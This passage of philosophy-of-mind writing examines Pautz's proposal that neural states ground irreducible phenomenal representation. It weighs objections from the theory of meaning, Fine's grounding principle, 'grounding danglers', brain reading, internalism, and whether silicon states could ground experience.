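Someone who keeps R = N can agree with Papineau that representing roundness has no effects of its own, since R itself can still make you reach for the tomato. She can also say that a blurry experience and a clear one are different neural states that represent the same thing.

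### A precedent in the theory of meaning

Paul Horwich and Stephen Schiffer had already proposed something similar for language. Schiffer asked what physical relation could connect the word "immaterial" with the property of being immaterial. Immaterial things, if there are any, don't reflect light or leave traces, so the word can't mean what it does because of causal contact with them. Horwich and Schiffer think meaning is irreducible in general, but that a word always has its meaning in virtue of some physical fact about it, such as how people use it. These facts needn't have anything in common from one word to the next.

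The comparison shows that a physicalist can accept irreducible representation without believing in souls. It is less helpful in explaining how N could represent roundness. We can see why people's use of "immaterial" gives the word its meaning, because they apply it to whatever they think isn't made of matter, and they have had plenty of contact with matter. But the chance-formed brain has had no contact with anything, and N seems no better suited to representing round things than triangular ones.

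Kit Fine has suggested that if a relation connects you with something real, then whatever grounds that relation should also connect you with it. You can refer to Paris, for instance, because maps, books and conversations link you to the city. The proposal violates this principle, since having N is supposed to relate the brain to roundness without any such link. Pautz replies that the principle has exceptions. A bag of flour has a relation to the number 1,000 just in virtue of its mass, and a red apple is an instance of redness just in virtue of being red. These are reasonable counterexamples, but in each we understand how the relation arises. The apple is related to redness because it is red, but the brain can't be related to roundness in that way because it isn't round.

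### The cost in unexplained links

Pautz acknowledges that his proposal has drawbacks. If N grounds the representing of roundness, N1 the representing of squareness and N2 the representing of leftward motion, there will be an enormous number of such links, and we could not derive them from any theory of what representation is. Pautz calls them "grounding danglers," after Smart's nomological danglers. The grounding theorist has about as many basic principles as the dualist. The main difference is that the grounding principles hold in every possible world, while the dualist's hold only under our laws of nature.

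Saying that the links are necessary doesn't explain them. If someone told us that we are simple souls, but that each soul necessarily depends on a body distinct from it, we would want to know why. The identity theorist's usual answer, that the two are one thing, isn't available for N and D.

The proposal also makes nature less uniform. Neural states in early vision, which can occur without any experience, don't ground irreducible relations to anything, and neither do the states of a car engine, so it is unclear why N should. Pautz answers that the links may look complicated and arbitrary only because we know so little about the brain. If neuroscientists discovered a general code connecting neural patterns with the properties we experience, we could look at a brain in a vat and read off which shapes it was experiencing. He mentions recent work on brain reading as a modest start.

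That work may be the wrong kind of evidence, because a program like Brouwer and Heeger's learns from people who are looking at known colors, and so relies on what the patterns track. To support the grounding proposal, the code would have to get from the pattern to the color or shape without this information. This hope is also in tension with the argument that led to it. When Pautz argued that phenomenal representation is irreducible, he denied that any general rule connects the neural states of all possible creatures with what they represent. If we found such a rule, an identity theorist could use it to say what the relation is, and she wouldn't need grounding. So Pautz has to hope for a rule that is general enough to make the links in human brains look less arbitrary but doesn't cover every possible creature.

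Internalists hold that the brain alone determines which shapes we experience. An internalist who thinks that tomatoes really are round therefore has another coincidence to explain, which is that the shapes we experience are the ones things actually have. Natural selection can explain why round things cause a state that makes us handle them well. But it would have favored that state just as much if the state had grounded an experience of a triangle, because the same neurons would have fired and moved our hands in the same way. A tracking theorist doesn't have this problem, since on her view a state represents roundness because round things cause it. Chalmers doesn't have it either, because he denies that things have the shapes we experience them as having.

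None of this refutes the proposal. Pautz quotes Speaks's comment that the irreducibility of phenomenal representation would be a surprising consequence of the identity theory but "no immediate objection" to it. However, anyone who accepted the identity theory for its simplicity has lost much of that reason. They might still prefer grounding to tracking because they trust the evidence about color, smell and pain, or because they can't believe that Swamp Harold feels nothing.

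Grounding also doesn't explain why experience must have a biological basis. Being red and being blue both ground being colored, and similarly, N and a state of a silicon chip might both ground an experience as of a round thing. If we knew why N grounds this experience, we could check whether the chip's state has the feature that explains it. But if the link between N and roundness has no explanation, examining N won't tell us whether the chip's state has a similar link to roundness.
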